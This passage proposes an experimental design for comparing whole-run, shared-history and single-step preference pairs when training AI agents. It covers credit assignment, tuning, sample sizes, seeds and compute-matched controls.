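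- Random whole-run pairs match a success with a failure on the same task, regardless of where they diverge.
- Shared-history pairs match a successful and a failed branch from the same point, and the loss covers everything after it.
- Single-step pairs use the same branches as the shared-history pairs, but the loss covers only the first action after the split.

Comparing the first two sets would measure the benefit of a shared history, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of narrowing the credit to one action. None of the text would come from an expert, so differences in style between two models couldn't affect the result.

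All three versions should have the same number of pairs and updates. Their learning rates can differ, because a loss over a whole run sums many more terms than a loss over one step. Each version should get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and $\beta$, on tasks outside the test set. The researcher should also train each version with and without an SFT term, then repeat the experiment with a stronger model's actions among the candidates. This would show whether either addition helps one kind of pair more than another.

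The test set would have to be larger than any in these studies. If two trained agents get different results on 20% of tasks, detecting a 3-point difference in success rate with 80% probability takes about 1,700 tasks. Each version would also need to be trained with several seeds, because repeated tests of one trained agent don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Another version of the comparison should use the same amount of compute as the branches to generate fresh runs from the beginning of each task, then train on whole-run pairs from those runs. This would test whether step labels help more than extra whole runs for the same compute, which is a separate question from whether finer credit helps when the data is the same.

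Success rates alone can't confirm that credit assignment explains an improvement, because an agent may improve for other reasons. A researcher could set aside some failed runs and use many extra rollouts to find the steps in them that did no harm. If training on whole-run pairs makes those steps less likely and training on single-step pairs doesn't, the two methods do assign credit differently. If the agent also fails more often once those steps become less likely, the misplaced penalties are hurting its performance.
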